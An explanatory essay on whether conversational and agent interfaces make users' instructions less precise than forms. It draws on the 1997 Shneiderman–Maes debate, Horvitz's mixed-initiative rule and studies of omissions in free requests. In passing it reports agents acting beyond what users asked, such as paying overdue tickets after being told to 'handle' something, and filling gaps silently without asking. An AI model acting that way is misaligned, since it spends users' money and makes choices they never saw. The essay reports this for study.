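# Does replacing forms with conversation make users' instructions less precise?

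## What changes when a form becomes a conversation?

A user interface is the part of a program through which a person gives instructions and sees the results. For most of the history of personal computing, people have used structured interfaces, giving instructions through fields, menus, buttons and objects on a screen. Someone booking a flight, for example, picks two airports from a list, a date from a calendar and a fare from a short menu. A conversational interface instead takes instructions as free text or speech, over one or more turns. Because large language models can now operate other software, a user can give these instructions directly to an agent, which is software that chooses and carries out actions on the user's behalf. The traveller can then request a flight in a sentence and receive the ticket by email.

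Interface researchers argued about replacing forms with conversation long before language models, most famously in a public debate in 1997. One worry is that a sentence specifies less than a form does, and that the software fills in the rest. Forms do more than collect data, and knowing what else they do helps in judging this worry.

### What a form does besides collecting data

An airline's booking form lists the details that the airline has already decided a booking needs, so travellers see a question about baggage even if they hadn't thought about it. A form can also show that a question was skipped. In the GOV.UK Design System's *Help users to Check answers*, part of the British government's guidance for its online services, an optional question that the user skipped appears on the summary page as "Not provided".

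Fields also limit what a person can enter. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) notes that "you can't point at a nonexistent object". The paper is about direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and see the effects at once, but a traveller using a drop-down list of airports likewise can't choose one that isn't listed. Forms have defaults too, which are values that apply unless the user changes them, such as one adult, economy class and no checked bag. A form shows each default in its field, where the traveller can see it, though she may not notice it.

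A well-made form shows users their whole instruction in one place before they submit it. The GOV.UK pattern puts the answers on a single page with "Change" links beside them, and returns the user to that page after a correction. The page also marks the step from filling in the form to submitting it, so it should make clear that nothing is complete until the user confirms, and its button should name the action, for example "Send your claim form".

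Web accessibility standards treat this last stage as a safeguard. Criterion 3.3.4, which NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* reproduces, covers legal commitments, payments and changes to a user's stored data. It asks for at least one of three protections: the user can reverse the submission, the system checks the entries and lets the user correct them, or the user can review and confirm everything first. W3C, the consortium behind the standard, gives the example of a traveller who enters the wrong date and ends up with a ticket she cannot exchange. W3C does not want a confirmation for every save command. Whether people read confirmations at all is a question for experiments.

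Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday, not too early" into an empty text box. The box doesn't list the decisions to be made, limit what the user can type, show any defaults or provide a summary. Sending the message may also buy the ticket.

The airline's side has hardly changed, though. Its reservation system still needs a flight number, a fare and a baggage allowance. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent's action as a choice of tool plus a value for each of the tool's parameters. The parameters of a booking tool are more or less the fields of the old form, but the agent now fills them in instead of the traveller. Older dialogue systems worked from an explicit list like this. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the design to GUS, a 1977 travel planner that kept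 a "frame", a set of slots each with its possible values. So a conversation can have a form behind it, which the traveller sees only when the system asks a question or reads a value back.

In exchange, the traveller can say what she wants in her own words. She can say "not too early" without settling on an hour, add a condition (under $300, otherwise the train) or a reason (the meeting is at three), or ask for something no designer thought of. Hutchins and colleagues granted that there is "great power in descriptions" even as they explained the appeal of direct manipulation. Pointing and clicking works poorly for repetitive jobs and for distinguishing one object from a whole class of them. "Cancel everything I booked for the Denver trip" is one sentence but might take fifteen clicks. They also noted that when an interface fits one domain closely, tasks outside that domain become awkward or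 impossible. A form is precise only about the questions it contains, and a traveller whose main concern is the three o'clock meeting may find no field for it.

### Gulfs and grounding

Hutchins and colleagues described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the terms in which the system takes instructions. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows afterwards and the person's judgement of whether she got what she wanted. In their example of the gulf of evaluation, an operator wants to control how fast a water tank fills, but the meter shows only the current level, so he has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in his head.

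Free text closes less of the gulf of execution than it seems to, even though the traveller can use her own words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses a newer term, the "gulf of envisioning", for the distance between what people intend to do with a language model and the prompt they write. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. They usually began with high-level prompts that left out assumptions and constraints the work should have followed. Three people is not much evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, since a form's designer has already worked out which assumptions and constraints to ask about.

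The gulf of evaluation may well get wider. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) describes a designer who asks an AI system for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark colour scheme. She cannot tell whether the system interpreted "professional" as dark, followed a common pattern for dashboards or chose arbitrarily. The traveller with a ticket for 11:40 is in the same position. If she had picked it from a list herself, she would know why, but the system could have picked it because of "not too early", because of the price or because it was at the top of the search results.

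People who talk to each other face the same uncertainty and have ways of dealing with it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. In one exchange they recorded, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". On their account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until he confirmed what she had heard. A contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person puts something forward, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. The two need only believe that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes.

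How much people check their understanding depends on the content. They want telephone numbers, addresses and sums of money word for word, so they repeat them back. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they had just heard more than 70% of the time. The GOV.UK summary page similarly shows users' answers back to them on a screen.

Clark and Brennan also argued that speakers try to keep down the joint effort of both parties and don't polish each sentence, because it often takes less work to say something rough and let the other person help. This makes "not too early" a sensible thing to say to a human travel agent, who will reply "is nine all right?" The same words are a poor instruction to software that does not reply until it has finished. A booking confirmation gives evidence of how the software interpreted the request, but it comes after the purchase.

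Voice assistants and text chat are both conversational interfaces, but typed chat gives users more chances to catch a slip. A writer can revise a message before sending it, and the text can stay on the screen, whereas speech fades and a speaker has to correct herself in front of the listener.

### Ambiguity, underspecification and unconfirmed assumptions

In everyday speech, people call any request that leaves something open "ambiguous". The word covers problems that need different fixes, so it helps to separate them.

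A request is ambiguous when its wording has two or more readings. "Cancel the meeting on Friday" could mean that the meeting takes place on Friday or that the cancellation should go out on Friday. A request is underspecified when the request and its context do not settle which of several actions the user wants, even if every word is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with sisters in three cities who says he will visit one of them. The phrase "one of my sisters" has only one meaning, but his listener still doesn't know which city he will visit.

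Context can settle what an instruction leaves open. In the same entry's example, an order for filet mignon doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw, but the answer is obvious both in a restaurant and at a butcher's. She and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. They treat ambiguity as a property of language, whereas underspecification depends on both the query and the information the agent has. The phrase "not too early" is also vague, because it has borderline cases, such as half past seven. That does no harm in conversation, but the booking tool needs a particular flight.

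An unconfirmed assumption is a value or interpretation that the system supplies and acts on without the user having seen or accepted it. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets although the user never mentioned paying.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a test for when an agent may act on a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which assumes that there is only one. The search displays one reservation but reports two matches. Under the test, the agent may cancel only if its observations show that there is only one reservation, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be reversed. A good agent can therefore skip many questions, because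 it doesn't need to ask about anything the records already settle.

Researchers define these words differently, so error rates for "ambiguity" in two papers may not measure the same thing. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, counts a request as semantically ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and as underspecified only if the missing information makes the task unsolvable. By those definitions, the Boston request looks more ambiguous than underspecified, since an agent could complete a booking without asking anything. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous information from missing information, and reports that missing information lowered agents' success more. But one of its ambiguous requests asks for a suitable summary of a file where the original asked for a line count, and by the encyclopedia's distinctions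 that wording is general rather than ambiguous.

### One sentence, 120 bookings

Suppose that 20 flights to Boston leave late enough that Friday, and the airline sells each in three fare types, with or without a checked bag. Then 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 different bookings fit the traveller's sentence, while only one fits a completed form. Specification precision is how much an instruction narrows the set of actions that would satisfy it.

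Bits give a convenient measure of the gap. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options, and the number of bits needed to get from 120 options to one is

log₂(120) = log₂(20) + log₂(3) + log₂(2) ≈ 4.3 + 1.6 + 1 = 6.9.

Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions would always be enough.

The figure depends on a few assumptions. The count of 20 flights assumes a cutoff for "not too early", say eight o'clock. If a seven o'clock cutoff added four flights, there would be 144 possible bookings and about 7.2 bits. The calculation also treats every booking as equally likely, which is rarely true. If the traveller's employer pays only for the cheapest fare without a bag, and the agent has that on record, 20 bookings remain and the gap shrinks to 4.3 bits. If her past trips give an even chance that she wants one particular booking, with the other 119 equally likely, the uncertainty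 is about 4.4 bits. Context like this reduces the uncertainty, which is the best argument for letting an agent fill gaps. Bits also don't measure how much each choice matters. The fare type contributes only 1.6 bits, but getting a non-refundable fare may matter far more to her than leaving at 10:40 when she would have preferred 10:15.

The same traveller now uses a form that fills in today's date, a Thursday, by default. She doesn't notice the date, picks the 10:15, a fare and no bag, and pays. Her instruction is as precise as possible, since it leaves exactly one booking and zero bits open, but the date is wrong. In one respect her loose sentence was better, because the 120 bookings it allowed included the one she wanted, which the completed form excludes.

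### Four points of failure

Several things can go wrong between the traveller deciding what she wants and getting her ticket, and studies of forms, voice systems and agents tend to measure one or two of them at a time.

A user may omit something that matters to her. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. In 176 of the 203 cases they examined where a user reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information that the first lacked. An omission need not do harm if the system asks about it.

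The system may also misread what the user did say. One paper describes an agent that is told to request $30 from Daniel and instead proposes to send him $30. The user had left nothing out, so better questions about missing details would not have helped.

The system may also fill a gap silently, for instance by choosing the cheapest fare because the user didn't specify one. This should be counted separately from omission. Wen and colleagues found that their agents often failed to recognise that a query lacked critical information, and often went ahead without asking even when they did recognise it.

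Finally, the user may not check, either because the system shows her nothing to check or because she clicks through a full summary without reading it. The Thursday ticket was an example of the second failure, and it happened on a form.

There is no reason to expect a move from forms to conversation to shift omission, misreading, silent gap-filling and checking in the same direction. Whether conversation makes instructions less precise therefore has to be answered separately for each. Free text gives a traveller more room to leave things out, but a chat system that asks good questions could still book the right flights after a vague request. Another system might understand everything the traveller wrote but fill in the missing details without saying so, and the traveller might not notice until they needed a refund.

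## What did the defenders of direct manipulation and of agents argue?

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two user interface conferences. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, and Maes's group built software agents. The magazine *interactions* published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), AI agents have revived the underlying question of whether an agent should work under a person's direct control or mostly on its own.

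The two speakers disagreed much more about who should carry out a task than about whether people should give instructions in sentences or on a form. These questions are separate, because a traveller can delegate a booking by filling in a form or direct every step of it in sentences.

### Shneiderman's case for control

Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the screen, predict what the system would do and feel in control of it, so that they would take responsibility for the result. His FilmFinder demonstration showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, plotted by year and popularity. Users could drag a slider to remove long films or click a button to keep only dramas, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Users could start with a rough idea of what they wanted, because each movement of a slider narrowed the options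 and showed what was left.

Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long each had waited for a decision about treatment. It contained some odd lines, which the researchers took for a bug until they clicked on them. The lines represented teenagers from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a picture, though software could probably find that cluster today.

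Shneiderman's doubts about instructions are harder to dismiss. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), which contains both sides' written positions for the second debate, he questioned whether a computer could easily work out what users intend, and whether vague statements of goals usually work. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), he added that even occasional surprises from adaptive software put people off, because they have to stop and work out what changed, and may not know how to change it back. Asking them first might help, but it also interrupts their work. His evidence for this was thin. He cited pilots who switch off automatic systems and people who don't trust themselves to program a video recorder. He preferred to give people larger control panels,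 on which they set the rules for an automatic process themselves, as a driver does with cruise control.

Shneiderman also complained that people who promoted agents usually avoided the question of who was responsible when one failed. His own camera became an example at the second debate, where Maes suggested that its autofocus was a kind of agent. Someone else was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. The autofocus had focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster in the background, without the photographer confirming that this was the subject. Shneiderman took some of the blame for not explaining the camera, gave some to the photographer, and suggested that the manufacturer might deserve a share for providing no useful feedback.

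### Maes's case for delegation

Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that holds information about a particular user's habits and interests, keeps running while the user does other things, acts without waiting for instructions and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people needed such programs because existing interfaces no longer suited the way computers were used. Twenty years earlier, users had put every file on their computers there themselves. By 1997 they were using computers to browse the web, which was vast, unstructured and always changing. Most new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of.

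Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, and that better controls don't remove the need. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it. On stage she called agents and direct manipulation complementary, but in the written positions that Maes and colleagues published, she predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation".

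Neither of her examples of agents combines a loose instruction with an expensive mistake, as the Boston booking does. Kasbah was an online marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. A user could tell her agent to sell a copy of *The Joshua Tree*, ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end. Those instructions are more or less a form with a field for each item, and the agent haggled within the limits the seller had set. Another agent, Letizia, needed no instructions. It tracked which web pages a person read and looked ahead for others on the same subjects, and the person could ignore a bad suggestion.

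Maes argued that users of a good agent must understand what it does and where its limits are, and must be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she had chosen to work on applications where errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right.

Maes had already predicted, in a 1995 interview quoted in Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* (2025), that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner didn't want. In the debate, she argued that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that agents were not special in this respect. But owners can hardly answer for choices they had no way of seeing, so her position on responsibility depends on her condition that users understand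 their agents.

### Where they agreed

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. He said he could have written her slide on understanding and control. He also accepted that adaptive algorithms could be useful out of sight, as in a car engine that adjusts its own settings, as long as users could still predict the result. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. She thought they disagreed partly because he had worked with professionals and well-organised data, while she had worked with untrained people on the web.

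Neither Maes nor Shneiderman argued for conversational interfaces. Maes pointed out that most agents did not use natural language. Shneiderman said natural language had not been a success, and named several commercial products that had let people query databases or run spreadsheets in English but had already disappeared. He argued that speaking a command uses the working memory people need for solving problems, and that pointing interferes with it less. Maes agreed that speech conveyed little at a time, and said it was often ambiguous. She would use it when someone's hands were busy, or to add a comment while the person pointed at something.

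### Should people have to learn the machine's terms?

Shneiderman had made a more direct case against natural language seventeen years earlier, in *Natural vs. Precise Concise Languages for Human Operation of Computers* (1980). He argued that ambiguous language does not help people form questions, while a precise notation may help them think of relevant ones. He noted that mathematicians, chemists, musicians and knitters all use special notations because these help them solve problems as well as communicate. A small set of well-defined commands also gives a beginner cues about what she can ask for. If he was right, the questions on a booking form help a traveller work out what she wants, and she loses that help when she types a sentence into an empty box, even if the computer understands every word.

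Without such cues, he thought, people would ask computers for judgements that computers should not make, such as whether a defendant is guilty. They would also waste time asking about data that the system did not hold. The database researcher Edgar Codd had met this problem in his own system and called it "semantic overshoot". A system can correct such mistakes by asking questions, but Shneiderman found this more tedious than choosing from a menu.

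He also set out his opponents' reply that people already know their own language, so they have nothing to learn, and that it gives them the most power and flexibility. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, made a related objection to programs that let users write their own rules for sorting email. The user had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date as her habits changed.

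This is a strong objection to command languages, which are precise only for people who have learned them. It's much weaker against a booking form, because a traveller can recognise "economy" in a menu without studying anything.

The evidence in 1980 was mixed. Staff in a city planning office used a natural-language system for a year, and it succeeded on 513 of their 788 queries (65%). After 90 minutes of training, ten naval officers used another system in a simulated rescue, and it responded properly to 258 of their 336 queries (77%). Shneiderman thought that supporters and critics could both find encouragement in such results, although his own 1978 experiment favoured a formal query language. The success rates have little bearing on current AI models, which understand English far better. But Shneiderman's argument that notation helps people think does not depend on how well the computer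 understands them.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for interfaces in which either the user or the system can take the next step. For example, systems should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, and ask when the answer is worth the interruption. They should also limit the harm from wrong guesses, and do less when unsure.

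His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar program. It analysed the message a user had opened and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, which she could edit before saving. If it could not identify the day, it showed her the most relevant week. Even a wrong guess usually left her near the right place in the calendar, where she could correct it.

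Maes and Kozierok had already given their agents two confidence thresholds. An agent suggested an action above the "tell-me" threshold and acted without approval above the higher "do-it" threshold. Users set the thresholds for each type of action, so they could demand more confidence for actions harder to reverse. Horvitz showed how to derive such thresholds by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

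Let *p* be the probability that the user has a particular goal, given the evidence. The expected utility of acting is *p* times the value of acting if she has that goal, plus 1 − *p* times the value of acting if she doesn't. The system calculates the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing in the same way, then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one costs 100, and a question that settles the matter costs 1. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that if the system has misread the user, she wanted nothing done. Then

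EU(act) = 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

EU(ask) = 10*p* − 1

EU(nothing) = 0

Acting and asking both include 10*p*, because if the system has read the user correctly, she gets what she wanted either way. Acting is therefore better than asking only if 100(1 − *p*) is below 1, so *p* must exceed 0.99. Asking is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.1. If the user can undo a mistake, reducing the loss from 100 to 5, the threshold for acting falls to 0.8.

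| *p* | Do nothing | Ask | Act, if a mistake costs 100 | Act, if a mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −94.5 | −4.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | −45 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 8.5 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 8.95 | 9.45 | 9.93 |

An agent that is 90% confident should ask before an action if a mistake would do serious harm, but go ahead if the user can easily undo it. With these numbers, cheap airline cancellation would do more to justify booking without asking than a slight improvement in how well the language model interprets requests.

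The Boston traveller's case differs a little because she certainly wants a flight, and the agent is unsure only which one. Asking her is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 whatever *p* is, since her answer leads to the right booking. If cancelling the wrong flight loses 5 and leaves her without a ticket, the agent should book without asking only when *p* exceeds about 0.93. If it can still book the right flight afterwards, the threshold returns to 0.8.

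### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, meaning that when the agent estimates 0.99, it is right in 99 of every 100 such cases. If it is right in only 95 and a mistake loses 100, acting is worth 4.5 on average and asking is worth 8.5. The agent should still ask if it is right in 98. Distinguishing 98% accuracy from 99% takes several hundred recorded decisions, and more for rare kinds of request.

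Horvitz initially trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If relevant messages make up a smaller share of a real inbox, a system trained on an even split will tend to overestimate *p* until someone corrects for it, although LookOut could also keep learning from its user. Maes and Kozierok reported that seven calendar agents became confident in most of their correct predictions and had low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. However, they tested the agents on simulated users and expected real people to be less consistent. Even an agent that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong can overestimate its accuracy in both cases.

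This is harder when a request has several gaps. If an agent fills three gaps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all three guesses are right only 97% of the time, which puts the whole booking below the threshold even though each guess is above it. An agent also can't calculate *p* for a gap it doesn't notice, and Wen and colleagues often observed current agents failing to notice gaps.

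The system also needs information about how bad an unwanted action or a delay would be for the user. Horvitz recognised that this varies. An unwanted window is worse when the user is concentrating on other work, and a delay is worse when she is in a hurry. LookOut came with default values, and users could change these or set the thresholds directly. But LookOut mostly opened windows and filled in drafts. An agent buying a ticket might need to take into account that the traveller would lose a client if she arrived late, which she may not have mentioned.

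A question may not settle anything either. If users say yes without reading, it catches no mistakes but still subtracts 1 from the booking's value. Choosing among 120 bookings would take seven yes-or-no questions, leaving 3 of the 10 that the right booking is worth. A form puts the choices on one page, and the traveller can skip those whose defaults suit her.

Finally, the rule counts only outcomes. A traveller who gets the right flight scores 10 whether she or the agent chose it. Shneiderman cared about this difference because he thought people accept responsibility for actions they control. A designer could add a penalty for every action the user had not approved, but choosing its size would require moral judgement as well as measurement.

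### The claims that experiments can test

Both of the original debaters are still debating the question. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, now proposes that people begin with a request in natural language, next to a control panel that reminds them of other possibilities. He notes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to request one. This repeats his 1980 argument, except that he now accepts requests in natural language. Maes remained optimistic about agents when she spoke to Rogers in early 2025, but complained that engineers were neglecting how people would use them. UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), which announces a rematch scheduled for November 2026, says neither side won the first time.

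Some of their claims can be tested by experiment. Shneiderman predicted that people using direct manipulation would learn quickly, work quickly and make few errors, and that they would achieve their goals more often by choosing from a display than by stating them vaguely. In 1980 he had described a suitable test. The same people do similar tasks both ways, half starting with natural language and half with the alternative, and the experimenter compares their accuracy or speed. If no natural-language system is good enough, a person can simulate one.

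Participants in such a test need something to ask for. If the experimenter gives them a complete description of a trip, they can copy its details into a sentence, and the result shows only how well each interface conveys a request that is already worked out. That wouldn't test Shneiderman's claim that notation helps people think, which predicts that people with their own goals, when writing freely, will omit details that a form would have prompted them to include.

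Maes's main claim is harder to test in a laboratory. She predicted that beyond some amount of work and information, people who delegate will do better than people who handle everything themselves, even with excellent controls. An experiment that gives someone a single booking and ten quiet minutes leaves out the overload her argument depends on. A fair test would give untrained people many tasks at once, preferably over weeks, and count both their mistakes and the tasks they never got to. She also claimed that users could hand over the details and still understand what an agent was doing. Researchers can check this by asking users afterwards. If many travellers could not say which fare their agent had bought or how to cancel it, that would be evidence against this second claim.

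## What do people leave out when they state a request freely?

Researchers can see what people leave out of a free request only if those people word it themselves. Shneiderman (1978), in *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions*, therefore gave people a decision to make and let them think of their own questions.

### Questions the database could not answer

The 22 participants were students in a programming course at the University of Maryland. They had to imagine choosing which department of a store to work in and write down every question they might ask a database of the store's employees. Each student did this once in English and once in a simplified version of SEQUEL, the query language that later became SQL. Half started with English. Before using SEQUEL, they spent 15 minutes on a four-page guide and took a short test.

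Shneiderman counted a question as valid if it was relevant to the choice and the database could answer it. The students wrote an average of 2.54 valid questions in English and 3.04 in SEQUEL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They wrote an average of 1.91 invalid questions in English and 0.23 in SEQUEL. Twelve students wrote at least one invalid question in English, and three did so in SEQUEL.

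Many of the invalid questions were reasonable ones for someone choosing a job. Students asked whether managers were lenient about lateness, whether people liked working in a department and how often it gave raises. But the database covered only employees' names, salaries, managers, departments, ages and years of employment, as the English instructions had told the students.

A question about a manager's personality is as easy to write in English as one about her salary. A SEQUEL query has to name a column in the table, so a student who wanted to ask about personality would have looked for that column and found none. Shneiderman thought English lacked this kind of cue.

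Students who began with English wrote an average of 2.90 invalid English questions each, while those who had already used SEQUEL wrote 0.90. Both groups were writing in English, so the language can't fully explain the difference. Students seem to have learned from the SEQUEL session what they could sensibly ask, and remembered it when they switched to English. Similarly, someone who has filled in airline forms for years may write a better request in a chat box than someone who has never seen such a form.

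The experiment gives only limited support to Shneiderman's belief that a precise notation helps people think of relevant questions. Students asked, on average, only half a valid question more in SEQUEL than in English. SEQUEL did clearly stop them asking for things the system didn't have. But a student who no longer asks about lenient managers may still care about them, so in this respect the English version captured more of what people wanted.

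The study was also small, and the students worked on paper, so they never saw a query fail and couldn't adjust. The SEQUEL session included training, worked examples and a test that the English session lacked. Shneiderman expected supporters of natural language to complain about this difference, and presented the experiment as an example of a method that others would need to repeat.

### Speaking freely and speaking to a form

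In *Predicting and Managing Spoken Disfluencies During Human-Computer Interaction* (1994), Sharon Oviatt of SRI International reports three studies of how smoothly people express a request. The 44 volunteers registered for conferences, rented cars, did their banking and made calculations. The system looked automatic, but a hidden person interpreted what they said or wrote. In one format, the screen prompted them for details such as where to pick up a car. In the other, they spoke or wrote in an open workspace, in any order they liked, and the system confirmed details as they went along.

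Oviatt counted disfluencies, which include "um", repeated words, false starts and self-corrections. The rates below are per 100 words.

| | Guided by prompts | Open workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, conferences and car rental | 0.78 | 1.74 |
| Speech, banking and calculations | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| Writing, conferences and car rental | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| Writing, banking and calculations | 1.10 | 1.42 |

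The differences were statistically significant for speech but not for writing. The prompts eliminated 70% of spoken disfluencies in the conference and car rental tasks and 59% in the numerical tasks. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the prompts.

Much of the effect came from the length of what people said. Oviatt fitted a line to the speech data from the conference and car rental tasks:

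disfluencies per 100 words = −0.32 + 0.26 × (words in the utterance)

The line accounts for 77% of the variation in the rate. It predicts a rate of 2.80 for a twelve-word utterance, or about 0.34 disfluencies. Two six-word utterances would contain about 0.15 in total. Splitting a long request into short answers, as a form does, should therefore more than halve the disfluencies. Prompts still helped when she compared utterances of the same length, which suggests that deciding what to say next is a burden in itself.

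The format also affects how complex people's language is. *Toward interface design for human language technology* (1994) compared structured and open formats in a similar simulation and found a substantial effect on complexity, as assessed by measures such as utterance length, variety of vocabulary and syntactic ambiguity.

However, a disfluency is not an omission. A traveller who says "Thursday, no, Friday" has given the right day. Someone busy planning a sentence may plausibly also forget to mention baggage, but disfluency rates can't show that. The evidence is weaker still for typed chat. The written rates point in the same direction as the spoken ones but don't establish an effect, though the samples were small enough to miss a modest one.

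### What real requests contain

More direct evidence comes from programmers. Projects on GitHub, a site where people share and maintain code, can give users a template for reporting problems. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used the headings of such templates as a checklist for 718 requests that people had typed to AI coding agents. They used a language model to sort the contents of each request and found that 64.2% stated only the problem or the desired feature.

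The table shows the percentage of requests that contained each additional kind of information. The last column covers tasks from two standard tests of coding agents built from GitHub reports.

| | Requests to agents | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs: how the program should behave | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Bugs: steps to reproduce the problem | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Bugs: software environment | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| New features: why the user wants it | 8.9 | 96.1 |

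The templates can't be credited with the whole difference. For one of the tests, professional developers had already removed reports that were too vague. For the other, the text that Kim and colleagues analysed included requirements added for the test. People who report a bug on GitHub are also writing to strangers, whereas a coding agent can usually inspect the user's files.

For real requests, Kim and colleagues looked only at the first one in each session, so their figures miss anything users added later. They also excluded 523 opening messages that contained plans drafted by Claude Code, an AI coding agent, because they wanted to study what users write themselves. Some of the users who sent these messages may have worked out the details with the agent beforehand.

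Most of the information users left out may not have mattered much, but the AI models did need one part of it, the description of how the program should behave. Kim and colleagues took complete bug reports, removed one kind of information at a time and gave the shortened reports to four models. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and miscellaneous details lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.8 percentage points in total, and none of these removals caused a statistically significant drop. Removing the description of how the program should behave lowered it by a further 8.0 points.

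Medical conversations show a similar habit, though nobody has counted the omissions as carefully. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. Users' messages averaged 24 tokens (words or parts of words). That is long enough for some questions, such as "What is a vasectomy?" But one person asked how to lower a laboratory value, and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never added anything to the original question.

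Medical tests of language models usually supply all the relevant facts at the start. Paruchuri and colleagues contrast these tests with a large user study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), which they cite as showing that the medical knowledge the tests measure can't account for the failures that appear when real people consult the models. A model that can interpret a full set of symptoms may still be of little help to a patient who mentions only half of them.

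### Giving people a format for their sentences

If writing freely leads people to leave out details, a template might reduce the omissions. In *Specification Format Effects When the Developer Changes from Human to AI*, Ogunseye (2026) studied 50 undergraduates in ten teams. The teams used Base44, which builds software from a description. They first described an application in plain text, then rebuilt it using either diagrams or user stories with acceptance criteria.

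A user story is a short statement of who wants something, what they want and why, such as "As a traveller, I want to filter flights by departure time so that I can reach a morning meeting." Acceptance criteria are the conditions that the finished software must meet. Both are written in ordinary English, but the format includes a motive and the desired behaviour, which people writing to coding agents mostly left out.

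User stories worked better than diagrams, by about half a standard deviation. The remaining errors were more often about layout and less often about the program's logic. Better specifications were also more likely to succeed at the first attempt, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But there were only ten teams, and if the correlation rests on one pair of scores per team, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Every team began with plain text, so any improvement on that first version could also have come from practice.

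Ogunseye also found that students who could explain what makes a good specification did not write specifications that followed their own principles. This suggests that advice on writing better prompts won't be an adequate substitute for a form, because people can know the advice and still forget it when they write.

### Why people leave things out, and what a form field can do

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "It crashes on empty input, fix it." She hasn't said what the program should do instead. She may not have decided whether it should show an error message or ignore the input. She may have decided but not realised that the agent needs to know. Or she may think the answer is so obvious that the agent already knows it.

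Kim and colleagues recognise that users may leave out a detail because they don't see its value or because their own intention is unclear. Counting missing details can't show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher could ask users for the missing detail as soon as they send a request. Users who can't answer probably hadn't decided, and the others could explain why they hadn't mentioned it.

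A form field can reveal that a user is undecided, but the field alone can't help her decide. A traveller who doesn't know when her meeting will end has no return time to enter. If the field is required, she will pick a time, and the form will record her guess as a decision. A field that accepts "not sure yet" would at least record her position accurately. To decide, she probably needs information, such as the price of a ticket she can change, and a form helps only if it shows that information beside the question.

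Form fields help most when people have the information but don't know that it matters. A patient doesn't need to know that her family history is relevant if the form has a field for it. The three researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues usually added missing information when they reworded their questions, but only after seeing an unsatisfactory answer. A field can prompt people for the same information before they get such an answer.

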